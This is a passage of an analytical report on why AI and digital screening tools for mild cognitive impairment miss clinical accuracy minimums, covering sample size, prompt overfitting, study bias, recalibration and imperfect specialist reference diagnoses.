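Developers rarely give clinics much help interpreting scores. *Smartphone- and Tablet-Based Tools to Assess Cognition* (van den Berg, van der Landen and colleagues) reviewed 50 studies of 37 digital tools. None specified what score, or change in score, was clinically meaningful. Only 12 of the tools had published data on whether a person gets a similar score when tested twice, which matters a great deal for anyone scoring near the cut-off.

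### Why the clinical-notes system missed more cases

The clinical-notes system's sensitivity fell from 91% on a balanced set of cases to 62% on a set in which a third were positive. CLAI attributes the drop to a "prevalence shift" that every medical AI system faces.

A change in prevalence alone cannot have this effect, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the condition. If a system finds 91 of 100 impaired patients, its sensitivity stays at 91% however many healthy patients are added to the study. The system also reads each patient's notes separately, so its result for one patient cannot depend on how common impairment is in the rest of the group.

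Prevalence and accuracy can still change together, because a group with fewer cases often has a different mix of cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. At that rate, going from 50% to 33% prevalence would raise specificity by a few points, which wouldn't explain a 29-point drop in sensitivity.

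Tuning the prompts (the instructions given to the language model) better explains the shortfall. In an early version of the study, Tian and colleagues tried several prompts on both sets of patients. Sensitivity barely changed with an untuned prompt (94% on the first set and 91% on the second), but it fell from 84% to 61% with the tuned prompts. They tested every prompt on the same patients with the same labels, so harder cases or wrong labels cannot fully explain the drop. The tuned prompts were probably fitted too closely to the cases used to write them.

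Patients in the second set also had about half as many notes as those in the first, and the system counted a patient as positive if it flagged any one of their notes. If each note gives an independent chance of detection, halving the notes raises the miss rate from 9% to 30% (the square root of 0.09), and sensitivity falls from 91% to 70%. For the tuned prompts in the early version, the same calculation gives a fall in sensitivity from 84% to 60%, almost exactly what happened.

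But it also predicts that the untuned prompt would fall from 94% to about 76%, and it did not. The untuned prompt may have flagged concerns on so little evidence that a few notes were enough, while the tuned prompts needed more. Mass General Brigham reports that the final system performed poorly when a concern appeared only in a list of problems with no description, which fits this explanation.

The score on the first set may also have been too high, because the researchers left out 33 "uncertain" patients in the early version. Leaving out uncertain answers can change a result greatly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test of GPT-4 in which doing so would have removed more than half of the recordings of people with Alzheimer's.

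Labelling explains a smaller part of the drop. An independent expert re-examined the disagreements between the system and the reviewers, and sided with the system in 58% of them. Correcting the apparent misses among these would raise sensitivity only to about 74%, recovering 12 of the 29 lost percentage points. Even 74% may be too high, because the expert looked only at disagreements, so cases that the system and the reviewers both got wrong still counted as successes.

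Chance was probably a contributing cause too, but not the main one. Even if all 200 patients in the study had been in the realistic set, the set would have contained only about 66 positive cases, and the 95% confidence interval around 62% would have run from 50% to 73%.

### How much chance matters

A tool that finds 40 of the 50 impaired people in a study has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. A study with so few impaired people can't show whether the tool misses about 33% of cases or about 11%.

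Most speech studies are about this size or smaller. Of the 19 studies from 2023 and 2024 that Jafari and colleagues list, 15 had fewer than 50 people with MCI. The smallest had 13 and reported 85% sensitivity, meaning its model found 11 of them. The model's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 96%.

The number of impaired people needed to show that a tool is above a minimum is roughly:

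impaired people = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (distance above the minimum)²

If a tool's observed sensitivity is 85% and the required minimum is 80%, a study needs about 200 people with cognitive impairment (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05²) to keep the 95% confidence interval from extending below the minimum. To include that many, the study must enroll about 1,000 participants if 20% of them are impaired, or about 2,000 if 10% are.

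Even a study of that size has only about a 50% chance of success if the tool's true sensitivity is 85%, because the observed sensitivity will fall below 85% about half the time. For an 80% chance, the researchers would need about 470 impaired people, or 4,700 participants at 10% prevalence. If the tool's true sensitivity were 90%, they would need only about 110 impaired people.

Because study results vary by chance, a tool whose true sensitivity and specificity are both exactly at the minimum will reach both minimums in only about one study in four. Some tools that narrowly miss the minimums may therefore be good enough, while some that narrowly meet them are not.

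Madden and colleagues' model had a sensitivity of 77% on one set of Pitt recordings kept apart from training and 93% on another, so scores can vary considerably within a single source. Across both sets, it detected about 99 of 118 recordings of people with Alzheimer's, or 84%, with a specificity of about 86%. By that estimate, it only just meets the detection minimum. The 44% on the new source is still unlikely to be due to chance.

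Even the random split of the data affects measured accuracy. When Kodama and colleagues repeated their analysis with 100 random splits of the same people, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. Under the bell-curve assumption, those two values correspond to finding 33% and 46% of cases at 85% specificity. The split they had originally reported gave one of the higher AUCs.

### What reviews of study quality find

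Reviewers use standard checklists to look for these faults. PROBAST is for prediction models and covers the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. PROBAST+AI is a newer version that covers machine learning. QUADAS-2 is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Innovations in dementia screening* explains that reviewers use QUADAS-2 to check whether researchers avoided comparing known cases with healthy controls, and whether they interpreted the test as they had specified beforehand.

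The most common fault is a lack of external validation. Young and colleagues found that only 7 of their 44 studies used external validation, as did only 5 of the 27 with a low risk of leakage. Thirty-five of the 44 did not control for other differences between the groups, such as age or the type of scanner. *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET in early Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2026 review of brain-scan models, rated seven of nine studies at high risk of bias because they had no external test set. Among the speech studies that Jafari and colleagues pooled, 31 used machine learning, and 26 of those relied on cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same data for testing.

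A study can be rated "high risk" and still be careful in other ways. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reports external testing separately from other faults because a missing external test set is enough to earn that rating on one of its PROBAST questions. Kodama and colleagues rated their own study at high risk under PROBAST+AI, mainly because all the data came from one region and they had no external validation. However, they handled cut-offs, calibration and random splits more carefully than most studies in this literature.

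No one appears to have counted how many studies of cognitive AI tools fix their cut-off in advance. The nearest evidence is from depression screening. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off instead.

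Reporting standards could make such choices easier to see. STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to state their hypotheses and how they chose the sample size, according to Korevaar and colleagues. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to AI. Better reporting can reveal a weak design without fixing it, and most of the models discussed here were built or tested too early for STARD-AI to have influenced them.

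### Recalibration, more data or a stronger model

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities or its cut-off to suit a new population, without changing how it ranks patients. It could help the clinical-notes system a lot. Under the bell-curve assumption, lowering specificity from 98% to 85% would raise sensitivity from 62% to about 91%, enough to meet the detection minimum. That estimate depends heavily on the starting specificity. If the true figure were 95% rather than 98%, sensitivity would rise only to 82%. Recalibration also can't find patients whose notes never mention a problem.

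CLAI proposes adjusting the system's threshold, but the system currently answers only yes or no, so the researchers would first need a graded score, such as the number of notes flagged. Another approach is to use two stages. In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, a small model with a prompt tuned for high sensitivity first ruled out notes that clearly contained no concern, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was the second stage.

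Recalibration would not help Kodama and colleagues' model, because its probabilities were already accurate. Of the people it gave a 30% chance of MCI, about 30% had it. The model falls short because its AUC is 0.72, well below the AUC of about 0.91 needed for detection.

More data narrows the confidence intervals and makes a chosen cut-off more reliable, but it doesn't correct a biased sample if the new data has the same bias. Much of the Pitt collection dates from 1983 to 1988, and a model trained on a thousand more recordings made in the same rooms by the same interviewers would learn the same shortcuts. Recordings from many clinics, covering the full range of impairment, would help with shortcuts, unrepresentative samples and chance.

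A stronger model helps only when the data contains information that the current model doesn't use. The Japanese check-up data contained little such information. The best machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for a simple score based on seven measurements, and a neural network did worse than either.

Speech seems to allow more accurate screening than current models achieve. Zhao and colleagues asked eight open audio models whether speakers in the Pitt recordings were impaired, and examined the more reliable ones in detail. The models' direct answers had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84. A simple classifier trained on the same models' internal activity reached 0.92 to 0.97, high enough for detection and in some cases for diagnostic support. The models evidently held far more information about impairment than their answers used, and better models or training could close that gap.

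But these speakers either had dementia or were healthy, and the classifier could have learned the background noise in the Pitt recordings along with the signs of disease. A more powerful model would be better at learning both.

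## Does the condition itself explain the shortfall?

Part of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of diagnosing MCI. Specialists often disagree about who has it, and researchers count a tool as wrong when its result differs from the specialist's diagnosis. Errors counted this way could explain why the average tool misses the Global CEO Initiative's minimums for MCI. They can't explain the worst failures, such as the speech model that missed more than half of the people with Alzheimer's disease in a new set of recordings.

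### Overlapping scores

Memory and thinking decline gradually, so there is no gap in test scores between people with MCI and everyone else. For *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability* (2024), McDowell, Tamburri and colleagues gave the same five tests to 259 older volunteers in Victoria, Canada, up to five times over six years. They classified people as impaired if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below average on at least one test. Of the volunteers, 126 were normal every time and 25 were impaired every time.

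On the word-memory test, the always-normal group averaged 18.3 at the start and the always-impaired group 13.7, with a standard deviation of about 4 in each. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that correctly cleared 85% of the normal group would detect only about 58% of the impaired group. On the reasoning test, the equivalent cut-off would detect about 84%, but both tests were used in deciding who was impaired. These figures also leave out the 108 people whose classification changed during the study, who are the hardest to classify.

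The overlap shrinks as impairment gets worse, so the short tests that Fink and colleagues reviewed missed fewer people with moderate dementia than with very mild dementia.

Scores also vary from one sitting to the next. Thompson, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening prior to primary care*, had 17 people take the Boston Cognitive Assessment, a ten-minute online test, twice, about two weeks apart. The correlation between the two scores was 0.81, which they describe as good. Suppose a clinic treats the lowest-scoring fifth of people as impaired. With that correlation, only about 65% of them would score in the lowest fifth again, even if nobody's cognition had changed. If the second sitting were used to check the first, the test would have a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 91%. It would fail the minimum for detection (80% sensitivity and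 85% specificity) because its sensitivity is too low.

A specialist's assessment should be steadier than this, because it draws on many tests and a history.

### Two definitions of the same condition

The number of people with MCI depends heavily on the criteria. Galati, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional and neuropsychological criteria for mild cognitive impairment show similar prognostic value*, applied two sets of criteria to the same 936 people near Milan, whose average age was 72. The conventional criteria require a complaint about cognition and at least one test score 1.5 standard deviations below average. The neuropsychological criteria require no complaint, but two scores in the same area of cognition must be at least 1 standard deviation below average. The share of people with MCI was 18.5% by the conventional criteria and 43.8% by the neuropsychological criteria.

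The published figures imply that about 447 people met at least one definition and only about 136 met both. A tool that reproduced the neuropsychological criteria perfectly would therefore have a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 64% when scored against the conventional criteria. If the two sets of criteria were swapped, the sensitivity would be 33% and the specificity 93%.

The neuropsychological criteria can also produce fewer cases. *The criteria used to rule out mild cognitive impairment* describes how researchers applied them to volunteers in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research project, and reduced the number classified as having MCI from 846 to 401. Galati and colleagues suggest that the criteria produced more cases in their own study because memory complaints are less common in the general population than in a clinic.

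A model trained on one project's diagnoses can therefore lose accuracy on another project's patients because the two used different criteria. Um Din and colleagues found that touchscreen tests were about equally accurate in the 24 studies that used one common set of criteria and in the other studies, which is evidence against a large effect. But this comparison would not reveal the effect if researchers had fitted each tool's cut-off to their own study's diagnoses.

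*Diagnosis and management of subjects with mild cognitive impairment in clinical practice* reports a 2023 consensus exercise in which Italian memory-clinic specialists called for standard investigations and fixed cut-offs.

### How often specialists agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between diagnosticians with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

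kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Specialists agree much less about MCI than about dementia. In *Evaluation of a research diagnostic algorithm for DSM-5 neurocognitive disorders*, a neurologist and a psychiatrist independently reviewed 29 case files. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for dementia but 0.47 for mild disorders, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.73.

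Larger panels in Norway had a similar problem. Kappa was 0.70 overall and 0.90 for dementia when nine experts classified 50 practice cases, according to *Distribution of device-measured 24-hour movement behaviours across the cognitive spectrum*. Kappa was 0.67 overall and 0.75 for dementia on 55 deliberately complicated cases, according to *Incidence of dementia among individuals 70 years and older in Norway*. *Neurological Disorders in Central Spain, Second Survey* reports a kappa of 0.76 for 27 neurologists who sorted 30 people into normal cognition, MCI and dementia.

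*High inter-rater reliability in consensus diagnoses and overall assessment* (Alkhodair, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher kappa of 0.835 for 42 people in a study of Asian Americans and Canadians. But the reviewers saw the original diagnosis before saying whether they agreed with it, which makes agreement more likely.

Kappa gives a rough idea of how often each specialist is wrong. Suppose two specialists each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and make their errors independently. Among 1,000 older people, 200 of them impaired, they would give the same diagnosis for about 820, and chance alone would produce about 615 agreements. Kappa would be 0.53, slightly above the 0.47 in the study of 29 files. An accuracy of 90% is therefore realistic for MCI, and may be too high. Specialists who read the same file may also make the same mistakes, which would raise kappa without making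 either more accurate.

In the same population, a tool that just met the minimum for detection would have a kappa of 0.57 with the reference diagnosis, and a tool that just met the minimum for diagnostic support would have a kappa of 0.69. To pass, a tool must therefore agree with a specialist more closely than those two specialists agreed with each other about mild disorders.

### People who later test as normal

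Many people with MCI later return to normal cognition. *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors* (Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues, 2025) followed residents of Hisayama, a Japanese town where over 90% of older people take part in regular surveys. Five years after an MCI diagnosis, 31% had normal cognition, 27% still had MCI, 28% had dementia and 14% had died. Among those under 75 at the start, 51% had returned to normal.

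Recovery often didn't last. Among people who had returned to normal by the five-year survey, 48% were still normal five years later, 33% had MCI again, and 6% had dementia.

Yearly tests show even more movement between normal and impaired results. In McDowell and colleagues' study, 43% of the 77 people who were impaired at the start tested as normal a year later. Over six years, 52 of the 77 tested as normal at least once, and 29 of those 52 later became impaired again.

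The rule for counting someone as impaired probably caused much of this. About 7% of healthy people score at least 1.5 standard deviations below average on any one test. If the five tests were independent, 29% of healthy people would score that low on at least one of them. At the start, 30% of the volunteers did. The tests are related, so chance would produce fewer cases than 29%, but many of the 77 may never have been ill. Most of those who returned to normal or switched back and forth had failed only one test.

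Reversion is less common in samples with more severe impairment. McDowell and colleagues cite pooled reversion rates of about 25% to 30% in community studies and 8% to 14% in clinics. In *Characterizing bidirectional transitions in mild cognitive impairment and post‐reversion*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated that the probability of reversion in another group of patients started at only 2%.

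In Galati and colleagues' study, people who returned to normal after a diagnosis were no more likely to develop dementia than people who had been normal throughout. Some of them probably never had a brain disease. Others may have recovered from a real problem, so a return to normal does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. But if a tool had classified someone without a brain disease as normal on the day of the diagnosis, that result would still have been marked wrong.

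### Marking a perfect tool against an imperfect diagnosis

Suppose a tool never makes a mistake, and researchers test it on 1,000 people, 200 of whom are impaired. The reference diagnosis, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, correctly labels 180 of the impaired people, misses the other 20, and wrongly labels 80 of the 800 healthy people as impaired.

The researchers therefore count 260 people as impaired. The tool flags 180 of them and correctly clears the other 80, but the researchers record those 80 as missed cases. The tool's apparent sensitivity is 180 ÷ 260, or 69%. Among the 740 people labelled unimpaired, the tool clears 720 and flags the 20 whom the specialists missed, for an apparent specificity of 97%.

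Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives general formulas for this effect. In the formula for sensitivity, every count is of people who are truly impaired or truly healthy:

apparent sensitivity = [impaired × reference sensitivity × tool sensitivity + healthy × (1 − reference specificity) × (1 − tool specificity)] ÷ [impaired × reference sensitivity + healthy × (1 − reference specificity)]

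How much errors in the reference diagnosis distort a tool's measured accuracy depends on prevalence. With the same reference diagnosis, a perfect tool would appear to have 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity at 10% prevalence, but 90% for both at 50% prevalence. When few people are impaired, healthy people make up a larger share of those diagnosed as impaired.

Sherwin also works backwards from a test's apparent accuracy to its true accuracy. In one example, a test appears to have 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity when compared with a reference that has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The test's true sensitivity is 91% and its true specificity is 86%, enough to meet the detection minimum.

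Um Din and colleagues estimate that digital tools for MCI average 81% sensitivity and 83% specificity. If half of the participants were impaired and the reference was 90% accurate for both groups, the same correction would put the true figures at about 89% and 91%, above the minimum even for diagnostic support.

But the correction fails for Ye and Peng's health-record model, which had 80% sensitivity and 75% specificity in a group where about 20% had MCI. If the diagnoses used as the reference were again 90% accurate, the model's true sensitivity would have to be about 126%, which is impossible. Either that study's diagnoses were more than 90% accurate, or the model and the diagnoses tended to be wrong about the same people.

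### When the tool and the diagnosis share mistakes

Sherwin's formulas assume that the tool and the reference make their errors independently. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that this assumption is often unrealistic, especially when both measure the same thing. Independent errors usually make a tool look worse than it is, while strongly shared errors make it look better.

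The table uses the same 1,000 people and the same reference diagnosis. Each pair of figures gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| What is being marked | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy, independent errors | Apparent accuracy, errors shared as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect tool | 100% and 100% | 69% and 97% | No errors to share |
| A second specialist, as accurate as the first | 90% and 90% | 65% and 88% | 100% and 100% |
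| A tool exactly at the detection minimum | 80% and 85% | 60% and 83% | 92% and 95% |

If the errors are independent, a second specialist would fall short of the minimum for detection. If the errors are shared, a tool that should only just pass would appear to exceed the minimum for diagnostic support.

Real tools probably fall in between. A healthy person who has always been bad at remembering lists will do badly on both a tablet test and a neuropsychologist's word list, so both may wrongly count that person as impaired. A health-record model has less in common with the reference tests, so errors in the diagnosis are more likely to lower its measured accuracy.

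### Short tests as the reference standard

Some researchers avoid the cost of specialist diagnoses by comparing a tool's results with those of another short test. A high accuracy score then shows only that the tool agrees with that test.

In *Utility of artificial intelligence-based conversation voice analysis for detecting cognitive decline*, Kuroda, Ono and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recordings of 263 patients at a memory clinic in Japan. They labelled patients who scored 23 or lower on the MMSE as declined and everyone else as normal. They tested the model on one-minute conversations in which 20 other patients talked about something fun they had done recently. It correctly classified 7 of the 8 patients labelled declined and all 12 labelled normal, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 100%.

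But 7 of those 12 "normal" people had a diagnosis of MCI, and the other 5 had memory complaints without measurable impairment. By the clinic's diagnoses, the model found only 7 of the 15 people with MCI or dementia (47% sensitivity), and it missed all 7 with MCI. Its only recorded error was missing a person with Alzheimer's who had scored 23, one point below the range labelled normal.

The model learned from labels under which all 78 people with MCI in the training data would have counted as normal, because the clinic's definition of MCI required an MMSE score of 24 to 27. The recordings still held some useful information. On the test patients, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.26 would have caught 4 of the 7 people with MCI without a false alarm, but this cut-off was chosen using those same patients' results and needs checking on new patients.

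The home-testing pilot used the MoCA as its reference and counted scores below 26 as impaired. Among its 32 participants, the online test had an AUC of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.0). The best cut-off gave 91% sensitivity and 71% specificity. The average MoCA score was 26.5, so a single point would have changed the label of many participants.

The MoCA also often flags healthy people as impaired, as it did in the BioCog study. A perfect tool scored against the MoCA in that group would have appeared to have 64% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Thompson and colleagues say that the MoCA is not sufficient for diagnosis, and they want larger studies with more extensive testing.

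### One cut-off for different groups

People can score low for reasons other than cognitive decline. Someone with poor hearing may not catch the words they are supposed to remember, and someone who is depressed may be slow or give up early. A person tested in a second language may name fewer animals in a minute. Studies often exclude these people, so the published accuracy may not apply to them. McDowell and colleagues left out anyone who had trouble hearing a normal conversation, and Galati and colleagues left out 50 people with depression.

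The MMSE's many false alarms among people with a middle-school education show that schooling has a similar effect. But the evidence is mixed. In another study that Fink and colleagues reviewed, the best MMSE cut-off did not differ significantly by age, sex or education. In a third, the Memory Impairment Screen raised false alarms about equally often among African American and white participants.

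Speech tools may be particularly vulnerable to differences in language and schooling. *Challenges and best practices for adopting and implementing digital cognitive assessments* (König, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to test one company's speech tool in Kenya, Chile, Egypt and India. The early findings include problems with low schooling, second-language use and a lack of local norms, but no error rates for each group.

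Suppose people with little schooling score half a standard deviation lower than others, whether or not they are impaired. A cut-off that gives 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity among people with more schooling would give 91% sensitivity and 70% specificity among those with less, doubling the share of healthy people wrongly flagged from 15% to 30%.

A separate cut-off for people with little schooling would restore 80% and 85%. Among 1,000 such people, 300 of them impaired, it would avoid about 102 false alarms but miss 33 more cases. That is about three false alarms avoided for each extra missed case, so the change would have almost no benefit for a doctor who would refer a patient at a 25% chance of impairment, but a large benefit for one who would refer only at a 50% chance.

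Separate cut-offs are justified on the grounds that a healthy person should not face a higher risk of a false alarm because they left school early. But low schooling may also go with a higher risk of real impairment, and a more lenient cut-off would then miss cases in the group where impairment is most common. The eRADAR researchers did the opposite at one site, inviting a larger share of Black patients and accepting more false alarms to avoid missing cases.

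Years of schooling are also a crude guide to how well someone used to think. McDowell and colleagues had compared people with others of similar age and education, but the always-impaired group still had an average estimated lifelong IQ of 109, compared with 119 for the always-normal group, although their schooling differed by only about a year. Some of the always-impaired people may simply have scored low all their lives.

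Comparing each person with their own earlier results would avoid this problem, but people's scores improve with practice. The share of volunteers classified as impaired fell from 30% to 24% over the six years even though everyone was getting older, probably in part because of practice. In *Computerised cognitive training combined with nutritional counseling in mild cognitive impairment*, all participants began with a MoCA score of 24 or less, and 55% scored above 24 six months later. The four treatment groups did about equally well, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from choosing people on a day when they happened to score badly.

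### Evidence that separates the two explanations

If the shortfall arises because MCI is hard to detect, the same tool should be less accurate for MCI than for dementia, even within one well-run study. If poor study design is the cause, accuracy should fall when the tool is tested on data from a new source, even if the condition stays the same.

*AI-based staging, causal hypothesis and progression of subjects at risk* tested an AI tool that used cognitive tests and brain scans on 426 patients. Its agreement with clinicians (kappa) was 0.90 for identifying moderate or severe dementia and 0.70 for mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or mild dementia. A tool can mistake patients in the milder group for either healthy people or more severe cases, so there are more ways to misclassify them.

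Comparisons between studies are less reliable. *Screening for Dementia in Older Adults* reports that the Mini-Cog had 88% sensitivity and 85% specificity for dementia among 2,015 people in the community. In the American review of primary care studies, its sensitivity and specificity for cognitive impairment were both far lower, so the difficulty of detecting MCI can't be the only reason for the drop.

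Madden and colleagues' speech model provides the clearest evidence against the condition itself as the explanation, because it had to detect Alzheimer's disease in both the old recordings and the new ones. Its sensitivity fell from 93% to 44%. If the new diagnoses had been only 90% accurate, with independent errors, sensitivity would have fallen to about 78%.

Diagnosing each patient twice could show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the reference diagnoses. Two teams of specialists would diagnose every patient separately, and researchers would compare the tool's agreement with each team to the teams' agreement with each other. If the tool agreed with the teams as well as they agreed with each other, a better model would probably not score much higher. Keeping only the patients on whom both teams agreed would not be enough, because those are also the easiest cases.

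Biological tests can help check the labels. When researchers applied the stricter criteria to participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, the people who still counted as having MCI had spinal fluid more typical of Alzheimer's and developed dementia more often. This suggests that the original group included many false positives. But such markers can't serve as the reference for impairment itself, because some people with amyloid in the brain think normally and some cases of MCI have another cause.

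Follow-up has a different weakness as a standard. Some people who develop dementia years later may have been well at the start, so a diagnosis that missed them was not necessarily wrong. Over 12 years, 145 of Galati and colleagues' 936 participants developed dementia. The conventional diagnosis of MCI at the start had identified 36% of them, with a specificity of 85%, and the neuropsychological diagnosis had identified 66%, with a specificity of 60%. By this standard, the specialists' own criteria fall below the detection minimum.

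McDowell and colleagues recommend yearly assessments for at least four years, which would be more informative than a single check a decade later. When a specialist diagnosed MCI and a tool did not detect it, normal results every year afterwards would mean the specialist was probably wrong, while steady decline would mean the tool probably missed a real case.
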